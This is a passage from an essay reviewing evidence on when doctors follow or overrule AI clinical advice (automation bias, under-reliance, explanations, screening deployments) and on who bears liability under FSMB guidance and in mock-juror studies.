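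Reconsidering is good advice, but a compromise between the two proposals is not necessarily safer. A short course needs its own evidence because it might expose the patient to bleeding without preventing enough clots. Without any default, doctors may also go back to treating every patient as an exception. Pozzi and colleagues take that risk seriously. They mention the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers in England, where five people were seriously injured after a person overruled a computerised safety system, and note that researchers have documented few comparable cases in medicine.

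To tell whether a disagreement is about facts or values, a doctor can ask whether it would remain if everyone accepted the same probabilities. Suppose, again with invented figures, that full treatment prevents three dangerous clots and causes four serious bleeds in every 100 patients like this one. A patient who considers a clot and a bleed equally bad should refuse it, but one who considers a clot twice as bad should accept it, because preventing three clots then matters as much as preventing six bleeds. Neither patient has made a mistake, and a more accurate AI could not settle the choice for them.

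Software's recommendations often contain value judgments that look like facts. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* states that most algorithms recommend the treatment that maximises life expectancy, though a patient may prefer the one that minimises pain. A sepsis system's alert cut-off also depends on how its designers weighed the harm of a missed infection against the harm of unnecessary antibiotics. A doctor can therefore accept all of such a system's predictions and still reject its recommendation for a particular patient.

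She should overrule the software because of what the patient values, though, and her own values carry no more weight than the designers' do. If Dr. Parker withholds blood thinners because she dreads causing a bleed, she has replaced the designers' preferences with hers. She should tell the patient that the software recommends treatment, explain the chances of a clot and a bleed, and ask which he fears more. If he fears the clot more, she may no longer have a reason to overrule the software.

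## How the final say affects trust in AI advice

The authority to overrule AI could lead a doctor to leave its advice unread or to accept it without much thought. One hypothesis is that doctors are more willing to consult AI when they are free to reject its recommendations, because reading one commits them to nothing. The rival hypothesis is that doctors discount advice even when it is right, because medical culture expects them to judge independently and answer personally for their decisions.

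If the freedom to refuse AI advice reassures doctors, we would expect them to use AI more when they have that freedom than when a hospital makes the advice binding. If the ethos of independent judgment makes them discount AI, we would expect them to often reject correct advice, even from a system with a better record than their own. Both could be true of the same doctor. In the sepsis case, the physician might read the warning because she is free to dismiss it, but still reject it because she thinks a good doctor makes up her own mind.

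### What doctors say about AI and their own judgment

Some doctors say they would accept AI more readily if they could refuse it. Huang, George and colleagues (2023), in *Are physicians ready for precision antibiotic prescribing?*, interviewed 30 physicians in Vellore, India, and 15 in Singapore about a future AI system that would recommend antibiotics. One senior consultant expected doctors to use a compulsory system rigidly "because you feel you will lose your freedom", and to be more open to one meant for particular infections. Most of the Singapore physicians liked the idea of the system, while most of those in India doubted that it would add to what they could already do. Both groups share a professional ethos of independent judgment, so that alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Familiarity with similar tools might explain it, since the Singapore centre already used rule-based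 software for antibiotics and the Indian hospital had none.

In a second set of interviews, doctors sounded more protective of their own judgment. For *Doctors' perception on the ethical use of AI-enabled clinical decision support systems*, Huang, Lim and colleagues (2024) told 30 Singapore doctors about a surgeon whose AI system recommends a narrow-spectrum antibiotic, which kills fewer kinds of bacteria, but who thinks a broad-spectrum drug would cover the infection better. Half of the doctors would have prescribed the broad-spectrum drug, because the system had learned only from local patients.

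The same doctors were slower to see that problem when nobody had pointed it out, so a doctor who insists on using her own judgment can still miss the reason to use it. In another scenario, the patient was a tourist from South India whose infection might involve bacteria that are rare in Singapore. Fourteen of the 30 doctors recognised the problem only after the interviewer asked where the system's data came from, and six never addressed it.

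Lamberts, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians*, come closest to asking about the ethos directly. They interviewed 20 Dutch hospital physicians about what good medical work consists of and how AI might change it. The physicians considered empathy, ethical judgment and the ability to read a patient's situation inherently human. They worried AI would leave less room for independent judgment and wanted a person to oversee it. But they welcomed its help with documentation and combining data, and some thought it could support analysis. On this evidence, the ethos makes doctors selective about which tasks they hand over rather than distrustful of AI in general.

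The review by Grosser and colleagues also found support for both hypotheses. Five of its seven studies reported fears that AI would weaken doctors' control over clinical decisions, while four reported that AI might strengthen it, particularly for less experienced doctors, by confirming their decisions or suggesting other options. Doctors in one study thought that voluntary use posed no threat to their autonomy, but this was the study from India and Singapore, so the review does not independently confirm its result. Only one of the seven studies specifically recruited doctors who had already used medical AI. Most of the others asked doctors to react to systems they had only read about or watched on video.

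In a survey by the American Medical Association (2026), 81% of American physicians said they used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023, and more than three-quarters thought it improved their ability to care for patients. The most common uses were summarising research and writing clinical notes, which rarely give a doctor a recommendation to overrule, so these figures only weakly support the idea that doctors adopt tools they are free to ignore. The association's published findings do not cover how often doctors reject AI advice. However, 85% of physicians want to be consulted or directly involved when their organisations decide whether to adopt AI, so doctors care about control over the choice of tools as well as over each patient's treatment.

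### The freedom to change an answer

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018), reports the best-known experiments on the freedom to adjust a model's advice, though the participants were not doctors. They predicted students' test scores and were paid more for accurate predictions. Beforehand, they chose whether to use their own predictions or those of a statistical model they knew to be imperfect. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its figures unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could move each figure by up to ten points. In a second experiment, people who could move a figure by only two points chose the model about as often as people who could move it by ten.

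These results are good evidence that a little control makes people more willing to use an algorithm. They are weaker evidence about the final say, because a doctor who has it can reject a sepsis warning altogether, while someone who can move a prediction by only two points cannot make it much worse. The participants also took no professional pride in predicting test scores, and their mistakes could not harm a patient.

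Using AI can also affect how a doctor's colleagues judge her. Haiyang Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, showed 276 clinicians one of three descriptions of a physician and asked them to rate the physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was about 5.9 for a physician who used no generative AI, 5.0 for one who used it to verify a decision, and 3.8 for one who used it as the main tool for deciding. A doctor who cares about her reputation therefore has a reason to make her own decision before she consults AI, or to consult it without mentioning it. The clinicians may have marked the physician down for giving up her judgment, as the ethos would suggest, or because they thought generative AI makes too many mistakes.

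### When the advice is wrong

In a randomised trial in Pakistan, doctors were free to reject bad AI advice but often did not, so their independent judgment did not reliably protect them from it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for physicians whose recommendations contained no errors. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

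These physicians could choose whether to use ChatGPT, and all of them had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate its output critically. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% in both groups consulted it. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, suggests that doctors might have too much confidence in technology, let the AI do some of their thinking, or feel that they share responsibility with it, a feeling that already abandons part of the ethos.

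The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, which did make that kind of comparison, wrong AI advice pushed diagnostic accuracy significantly below the baseline.

Earlier work had already found that experience only partly protects doctors against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The drops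 were this large partly because the researchers had used the first ten suggestions to try to win the radiologists' confidence. A real product that was wrong about nearly a third of mammograms would probably lose that confidence.

### When the advice is right

Doctors also turn down correct advice. To measure how often, an experiment has to record their own opinion before they see the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answer and cited sources from a language model called CORA, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

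The physicians could have gained more from CORA. In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and the physicians did not adopt its answer in 61 of them. In another 48, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and they kept their own answer in 31. So when they held out against CORA and only one side was right, the physicians were right in 31 of 92 decisions, or 34%, well below the 50% needed in the example of 100 patients. The counts also imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of the decisions. Consulting it made the physicians much more accurate, but they still finished about five percentage points below it.

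This pattern predates current language models. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave 180 radiologists an AI's predictions for chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, yet its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists gave too little weight to the predictions relative to their own reading, and they treated the two as independent even though both came from the same image.

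Goh and colleagues (2024) found something similar with GPT-4, in a trial that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises. They randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 on top of the usual reference sources. The median diagnostic score was 76% for physicians with access and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. Professional pride may partly explain why access made so little difference, but the physicians also had to write their own questions, and many may not have known how to get good answers from the model.

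Later trials suggest that doctors can learn to get more from AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025) reports a trial of 60 physicians who had first trained in AI, in which those with access to a language model scored much higher than those without. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites another randomised trial, in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) includes a small study in which nine primary care physicians planned care for written cases. With AI assistance, the share of plans that fully followed the guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, mainly because the physicians left out fewer steps. Doctors kept the final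 say in all of these trials, including the one where they gained almost nothing, so this cannot explain why the results differ.

### Advice that leaves the doctor more room

If doctors value independent judgment, they might do better with a set of options than with a single answer. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 228 American critical care physicians. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure in up to six complex cases of sepsis. The researchers randomly assigned them to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without AI. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

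| Advice | Physicians' choices that were optimal | Optimal if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The physicians did best with the most directive advice, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with advice on which options to avoid. None of the three kinds of advice was clearly better than no AI. The AI's recommendations had looked better than doctors' actual decisions across 6,928 earlier patients, but the AI did poorly in these cases, which the researchers chose for their complexity. Physicians who saw a single recommendation therefore did far better than they would have by following it.

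Part of the explanation is that physicians adapted poor recommendations, for example by giving a little less fluid than the AI proposed. Sivaraman and colleagues compared how often physicians chose a treatment adjacent to the recommended one with and without AI. With AI, that share fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the recommendation was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor. The rise alone could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two changes. However, physicians also became more likely to choose exactly what the AI recommended, by about as much when it was poor as when it was good.

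A firm opinion from the AI seems to have made some physicians reconsider the patient. One wrote that it felt like "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Several physicians who were given options to consider complained that the options contradicted each other, and the researchers suspect that comparing them distracted from the case. Only seven physicians mentioned thinking harder because of the AI, so this explanation is tentative. Still, the experiment gives designers little reason to make advice vaguer for the sake of a doctor's autonomy. A doctor can refuse a clear recommendation as easily as a vague one, and she can more easily see what she would be refusing.

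### Screening centres and clinics

Doctors in experiments know that no patient depends on their answers, but radiologists in Germany's breast screening programme were examining real patients' mammograms when they rejected most of an AI system's warnings. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, known as the PRAIM study, covered more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each decided whether to use the AI for that examination. If a radiologist using it marked a mammogram as normal but the system had classified it as highly suspicious, a "safety net" warning prompted a second look.

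The safety net issued about 4,000 warnings. Radiologists changed their minds in response to a little over a quarter of them, which led to about 200 diagnoses of breast cancer. The warnings they rejected are harder to judge, because a woman who is not recalled does not have a biopsy, and a missed cancer may not come to light for years. The radiologists had learned how to interpret the system before it went live. Because it gave no prediction when it was unsure, warnings appeared in fewer than 2% of the examinations read with AI, which may help to explain why radiologists considered them more carefully than doctors usually consider drug-safety alerts.

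Clinicians at Penda Health, a group of clinics in Nairobi, had the final say over two versions of the same AI tool but used them differently. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that the February 2024 version often gave correct and usable feedback that clinicians did not act on. The January 2025 version ran in the background during the visit and marked its concerns green, yellow or red. Clinicians had to look at red warnings but could reject them. Penda also coached clinicians and tracked how they responded. In a study of almost 40,000 visits, clinicians with the new version made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. The final say does not explain why clinicians used the two versions differently, since they had it with both, but the timing of the feedback, the coaching or a better model may.

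Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a later trial, apparently of the same tool, in which researchers randomly assigned groups of clinicians or clinics. The trial found better treatment plans but no statistically significant reduction in treatment failure after 14 days.

Over-reliance may also be milder at work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's assessments from the notes of doctors who did not, and concluded that the doctors had not simply copied the chatbot. But the notes would look just as similar if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

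### Why trust and reliance come apart

Doctors' stated opinions of AI do not reliably predict how they use its advice. In *Do as AI Say*, Susanne Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians chest X-rays and diagnostic advice. People had written all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they believed it came from AI, but wrong advice made their diagnoses worse regardless of the label.

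A rating reflects a doctor's general opinion of a source, but a suggestion can affect her decision about a particular patient without her noticing. She may look hardest at the part of the X-ray that the advice mentions and see what she expects to see. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, so even a sceptical doctor may go along with it if she has no time to check.

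Trust also means different things in different studies. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 315 cases. They preferred the reasoning of a model that could look things up and use other tools in 84.1% of cases, and ranked its final decision as the one they would most readily adopt in 48.9%. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the physicians compared two models' reasoning but three models' decisions. Even so, a doctor can like how a model reasons without wanting to act on its conclusion. The physicians also sometimes ranked a wrong decision first, though they were only ranking answers, not treating patients.

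*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance, without mentioning trust, as telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. If a share *p* of the advice is right, and a doctor follows a share *a* of the right advice and rejects a share *b* of the wrong advice, she responds properly to a share *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* of all the advice.

In an experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw only its overall advice followed 67.8% of the right advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice, so they were right to follow or reject it in 61.8% of trials (0.75 × 67.8 + 0.25 × 43.8). Following all of the advice would have raised that to 75%. Across the whole experiment, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials and were right to do so in 9.7% of trials, or about 32% of their overrides. The share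 was similar for the dermatology physicians, at 34%.

The formula also explains why the final say alone does not prevent over-reliance or under-reliance. It allows a doctor to reject advice but gives her no information about which advice to reject. If she becomes more independent in general, she will reject more of both the right and the wrong advice. If she rejects ten percentage points more of each, she loses 7.5 points and gains 2.5 when the AI is right 75% of the time. With an AI that is right only 25% of the time, the same change would help her.

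### Explanations and first opinions

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations did not supply that information, though designers often hope they will. The AI drew on several kinds of data, and some participants saw separate advice for each kind, explanations, or both. Those who saw both followed 77.4% of the right advice instead of 67.8%, but rejected only 35.4% of the wrong advice instead of 43.8%. Their overall result still rose from 61.8% to 66.9% because most of the advice was right. They complied more but were no better at telling good advice from bad, so the same explanations could have made their decisions worse with a less accurate AI.

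Chanda and colleagues found a similar problem with citations. They asked physicians to judge whether the sources CORA displayed supported its answer, regardless of what they thought of the answer.

| | Physician saw a supporting citation | Physician saw no supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

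Relying on citations made some sense, because CORA was right more often when a source supported its answer. But in 23 cases the physician was right and CORA was wrong, yet a citation seemed to support CORA's answer. The physician gave up the right answer in 15 of those cases. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the questions with misleading citations may also have been the hardest. A doctor should still check whether a cited source applies to her patient, since a passage can support an answer but describe a different illness from the one her patient has.

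Other explanations have worked better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists diagnosed most accurately when the model set out its reasoning step by step, and less accurately when it gave only a diagnosis or a list of possible diagnoses. But that result is for overall accuracy, which can rise because doctors follow more of a good model's advice, as it did in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*.

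Warning doctors that a specific AI answer may be wrong could help them more than explaining the answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which came with deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The trial cannot separate the effects of the two aids because the physicians received them together. The physicians may also have followed the traffic light instead of thinking harder, and the light would not warn them if all the models made the same mistake.

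Asking for the doctor's opinion first prevents the AI from shaping her first impression and leaves a record of what she thought. But Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found a drawback in *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they and the AI disagreed. They may have wanted to defend the answers they had already given. Chanda and colleagues also asked for an answer first, but their results don't show whether the order helped, because they had no group that saw CORA's answer straight away.

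A hospital can use a doctor's first opinion without asking her to weigh it against the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes collecting human and AI judgments independently and combining them, which it found more accurate than giving people AI advice. This would suit a screening programme with many yes-or-no readings. It would suit the sepsis case less well, because the physician can choose to wait, run a test or change the dose, and because combining the answers by formula takes away part of her final say.

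If the doctor gives her opinion first, the AI probably should not see it before answering. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* that clinicians' input can push an AI toward either accurate or harmful advice. An AI that has read "probable heart failure" may simply repeat the doctor's view.

### The effect of the ethos itself

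None of these studies isolates the effect of the ethos of independent judgment. Dietvorst and colleagues varied people's freedom to change an answer, but their participants were not doctors. Sivaraman and colleagues varied the form of the advice, but every physician kept the final say. Yang and colleagues measured what clinicians thought of a colleague but did not observe anyone making decisions. When doctors in the other studies rejected correct advice, they may have done so out of professional pride, or because they were overconfident, did not know the AI's record, or had seen too many false alarms. In Dratsch's experiment, the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions, but they may have had a stronger ethos than their junior colleagues or may just have been better at reading mammograms.

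A more direct experiment would give physicians the same cases, advice and information about the AI's accuracy. Researchers would tell a random half that each of them decides alone and answers for the result, and tell the rest that they share the decision with a panel. If sole responsibility makes doctors discount advice, the first group should reject more of both the right and the wrong advice. If it makes them more careful, they should reject more of the wrong advice but follow more of the right advice. The experiment could still miss an effect that takes years of training to develop, because physicians who have long expected to take the blame may keep expecting it whatever the researchers tell them. To detect such an effect, researchers would also need to test the same medical students with this kind of advice at the start and end of their training.

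## Who answers for following or rejecting the advice

Doctors learn in training to expect blame when a patient does badly, but they can answer for a decision in other ways too. Suppose the physician in the sepsis case withholds antibiotics, and the man turns out to have a bloodstream infection that keeps him in intensive care for two weeks. She has to explain her decision to him and his family. Her colleagues may blame her. Her medical licensing board may discipline her, and a court may award the man damages, which she, her insurer or her employer would pay.

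Explanation, blame, discipline and damages each have their own conditions. Anyone who took part in a decision can explain it, whether or not they did anything wrong. Blame is fair only if the doctor could have known better and acted differently, and it often depends on her conduct afterwards. The surgeons Bosk studied forgave a badly placed stitch more readily than an attempt to hide a complication. A board can discipline a doctor who has harmed nobody, because its job is to protect her future patients. To win damages for negligence, a patient has to show that the doctor owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and injured him as a result. A reckless doctor whose patient comes to no harm therefore owes no damages, though she could still lose her licence. People and companies can also owe damages without deserving blame. An employer usually pays for its employees' negligence,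 and under strict liability a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took every care.

### The argument from control

The usual argument for holding the doctor responsible is that she controls what happens to the patient, because she can overrule the advice. On this view, whoever controls the outcome must answer for it, so the doctor is responsible whether she followed the software or rejected it. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards that license American doctors, takes a similar position in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). It holds that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm.

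The argument works well for the sepsis case as described so far. The physician has examined the man, knows about the water tablets, has time to ask for a heart scan and can start antibiotics with a single order. If she gets it wrong, she can hardly say that the decision was not hers.

A physician's authority to overrule an AI system gives her less control when she is short of time. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that introduces a system that performs better than doctors at detecting sepsis or planning cancer treatment. The clinic asks its physicians only to check the system's output and, because checking is quicker than a full assessment, gives them more patients. Suppose a physician there sees 80 patients in an eight-hour shift, or one every six minutes, and the system is right about 90% of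 them. The eight wrong recommendations look just like the other 72, so she would have to assess all 80 patients properly to catch the errors, and the clinic hasn't left her enough time to do that.

A doctor may also lack the information to notice a mistake. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians read cases about critically ill neurological patients, with AI advice. When the researchers had steered the advice towards a harmful choice, the physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% otherwise. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation. The study has not been peer reviewed, and advice designed to mislead is probably harder to catch than an ordinary error. The physicians still avoided a harmful decision about half the time when the advice was manipulated, so they kept some control even though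 almost none of them noticed the tampering.

Sometimes the doctor has no real alternative. Suppose she would reject the sepsis warning only if a scan confirmed heart failure, and nobody can do one until morning. She can still choose between giving antibiotics and waiting, but she cannot tell which is better for this man, so she has no more control over whether she is right than someone calling a coin toss.

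One reply is that the doctor is responsible for getting into this position. A senior doctor who agreed to supervise 80 patients a day, knowing she could not do it properly, shares responsibility for the results. A trainee who would have lost his post by refusing had much less choice. If he warned his managers about the workload and they ignored him, they are more to blame than he is.

The other premise, that whoever controls the outcome must answer for it, applies to the developer and the hospital as well as the doctor. The developer chose the training data and the cut-off for warnings. The hospital bought the system, decided where to use it and set the number of patients per doctor. Giorgetti and colleagues argue that an X-ray or a heart tracing only records the patient's condition, whereas a decision support system combines the findings with medical knowledge and produces a finished recommendation.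 They think it would be unreasonable to hold the physician solely liable for a decision she did not make alone. But a human consultant also produces a finished recommendation, and the treating physician still answers for acting on it, while the consultant answers for the quality of the advice. By analogy, the developer and the hospital should answer for bad software, but this should not excuse a doctor who ignored obvious signs that it was wrong.

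How much control a doctor needs also depends on what she has to answer for. If she clicked "accept" on a recommendation she had no time to read, she can still tell the patient so, and he deserves to know. She must have had more control than that to be blamed. Damages may not require the payer to have had any control, since an employer can owe them for a decision it knew nothing about. The argument therefore gives good support to a duty to explain but much weaker support to making the doctor alone pay.

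### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the human operator nearest an accident can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having limited control over the system. She compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator's taking the blame protects the system and the people who built it.

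Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators believed it had closed because of a control panel light, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. She also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. In both cases the people at the controls made mistakes, but designers and managers had made those mistakes more likely.

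The physician in the sepsis case is not much like those pilots, because she never handed the patient over to a machine. The physicians in the imagined clinic are more like them, because they would lose practice at full assessments and then have to take over in the cases where the system fails.

Tom Lawton and colleagues applied a similar idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024). They warned that a clinician who acts on a system's recommendation could be legally liable for its errors as well as her own. Giorgetti and colleagues take the phrase "liability sponge" from Elish and Tim Hwang, and add that the physician may take the blame for a workflow the hospital designed.

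So far this is mostly a prediction. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, points out that there is no body of English case law applying negligence to medical AI. NHS hospitals pay the damages when doctors they employ are negligent, and since 2019 a state scheme has covered claims about NHS general practice in England. For most doctors there, the greater danger is therefore taking the blame and facing disciplinary proceedings. Doctors in private practice, who buy their own cover, have more to fear from damages.

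### A rationale for following and a record of departing

A doctor can be disciplined without any claim for damages, so the FSMB guidance matters even to doctors whose employers would pay any damages. State boards can suspend a doctor's licence, and although the guidance does not bind them, they are likely to consult it.

Under FSMB's guidance, a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. She should be prepared to explain why she followed a recommendation. Following one without a rationale may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. If she departs from a recommendation, she should document her reasons and be prepared to defend her decision if the patient is harmed. Her reason for disagreeing should generally be that following the recommendation "would not uphold the standard of care".

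Read literally, that last sentence makes the AI's recommendation the default. The standard of care often allows more than one course of action. In the sepsis case, the software recommends antibiotics now, while the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's guidelines allow a short investigation first. The physician thinks waiting until ten o'clock is somewhat better for this man, but she would not call immediate antibiotics substandard, because many good doctors would give them. She therefore has a reason to wait, but not the kind FSMB generally expects. If the recommendation had come only from the infectious disease specialist, the physician would need no such reason. Much of clinical judgment consists of choosing the better of two acceptable options, and under a literal reading the software would determine that choice whenever it made a recommendation.

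Other parts of the guidance count against this reading. The word "generally" allows exceptions. FSMB considers it a violation of professional duty to apply no human judgment to an AI's output, so a doctor cannot protect herself by always agreeing. It also wants the record to show how she used any AI result, so following the advice takes some paperwork too. And if the patient refuses the recommended treatment, giving it would breach the standard of care. FSMB probably meant that doctors should have a clinical reason for disagreeing, but worded it too narrowly.

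Even so, the guidance favours following the AI. A doctor needs a narrower kind of reason to reject the advice than to follow it, and FSMB explicitly tells her to document her reason for rejecting it. Following the advice is therefore easier when she is busy and unsure. She also has reason to worry about her notes, since FSMB reports that inadequate medical records were the basis for 6% of boards' disciplinary actions between 2015 and 2019.

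Favouring the AI by default would be reasonable for some systems. In the example of 100 patients, the AI was right in most of its disagreements with the doctor, so it made sense to ask her for a good reason before she overruled it. But FSMB's expectation applies to any AI tool she uses, even one whose warnings are mostly false alarms. It would be better to ask the doctor to record why her choice is at least as good for this patient as the AI's advice, and to require stronger reasons when tests have shown that the system is usually right in such disagreements.

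FSMB does not want to ban systems whose calculations nobody can follow, because they may still benefit patients. It expects the doctor to offer a "reasonable interpretation" of how such a system reached its output, and to explain why following or ignoring that output meets the standard of care. She can justify her decision without knowing how the system works. If she must also explain the software, she may invent a plausible story that does little to help the board judge her decision. FSMB's recommendation that hospitals give doctors reports on each tool's performance is more useful, because a doctor could cite the tool's error rate for patients like hers.

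It's also unclear when these duties begin. FSMB ties them to the physician's choice to use AI, but a hospital's sepsis software may display its warning whether or not she wants it. If the duties apply anyway, the hospital has created an obligation for her by switching on an alert. If they don't, she could avoid them by saying she never chose to use the software.

### Advice right or wrong, followed or rejected

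Whether a doctor owes damages depends more on the standard of care than on whether the AI was right. W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen explain this in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which predicts how American courts would treat each combination of advice, decision and result. The table follows their analysis, and each column gives the likely legal result for the doctor. "Right" advice means advice that would have been best for the patient.

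| | The AI recommended standard care | The AI recommended something else |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | No injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |
| Right advice, rejected | Injury and liability | Injury but no liability |
| Wrong advice, followed | Injury but no liability | Injury and liability |
| Wrong advice, rejected | No injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |

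A doctor is liable only when she departs from standard care and the patient is injured, whatever the AI advised. If she follows standard advice that turns out to be wrong for the patient, she is not liable, because she has still done what a competent doctor would do. The same is true if she rejects nonstandard advice that turns out to be right.

An AI system can do the most good when it recommends something better than standard care, but in those cases a doctor takes on a legal risk by following the advice and none by ignoring it. Price, Gerke and Cohen conclude that the law encourages doctors to use AI to confirm decisions they would have made anyway.

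The table is harder to apply when experts disagree about what standard care is. In the sepsis case, where the guidelines allow a short delay, each side in a lawsuit could find an expert to support it. Standards also change, so ignoring a tool may become negligent if most competent doctors come to rely on it. According to *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim*, by the English law firm Browne Jacobson, a professional could be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

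### How mock jurors judged doctors

In the United States, a jury may decide whether a doctor met the standard of care, and jurors may not reason as lawyers predict. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Each of 2,000 American adults read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended standard or non-standard care, a physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged the physician more favourably if he accepted a recommendation of standard care than if he rejected it. Rejecting a recommendation of non-standard care gave him no similar protection, even though he then provided standard care.

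The first result fits the table, but the second does not. Lawyers would expect a doctor who followed unusual advice to be judged clearly more harshly than one who gave the usual treatment. The participants seem to have treated the AI's recommendation as some evidence of what a reasonable doctor would do. If real jurors did the same, doctors would face less legal risk from following a good but unusual recommendation than Price, Gerke and Cohen suggested.

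In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues had more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the AI's role varied. The table gives the percentage of participants who sided with the patient.

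| | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned that 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and participants learned that half of its warnings are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

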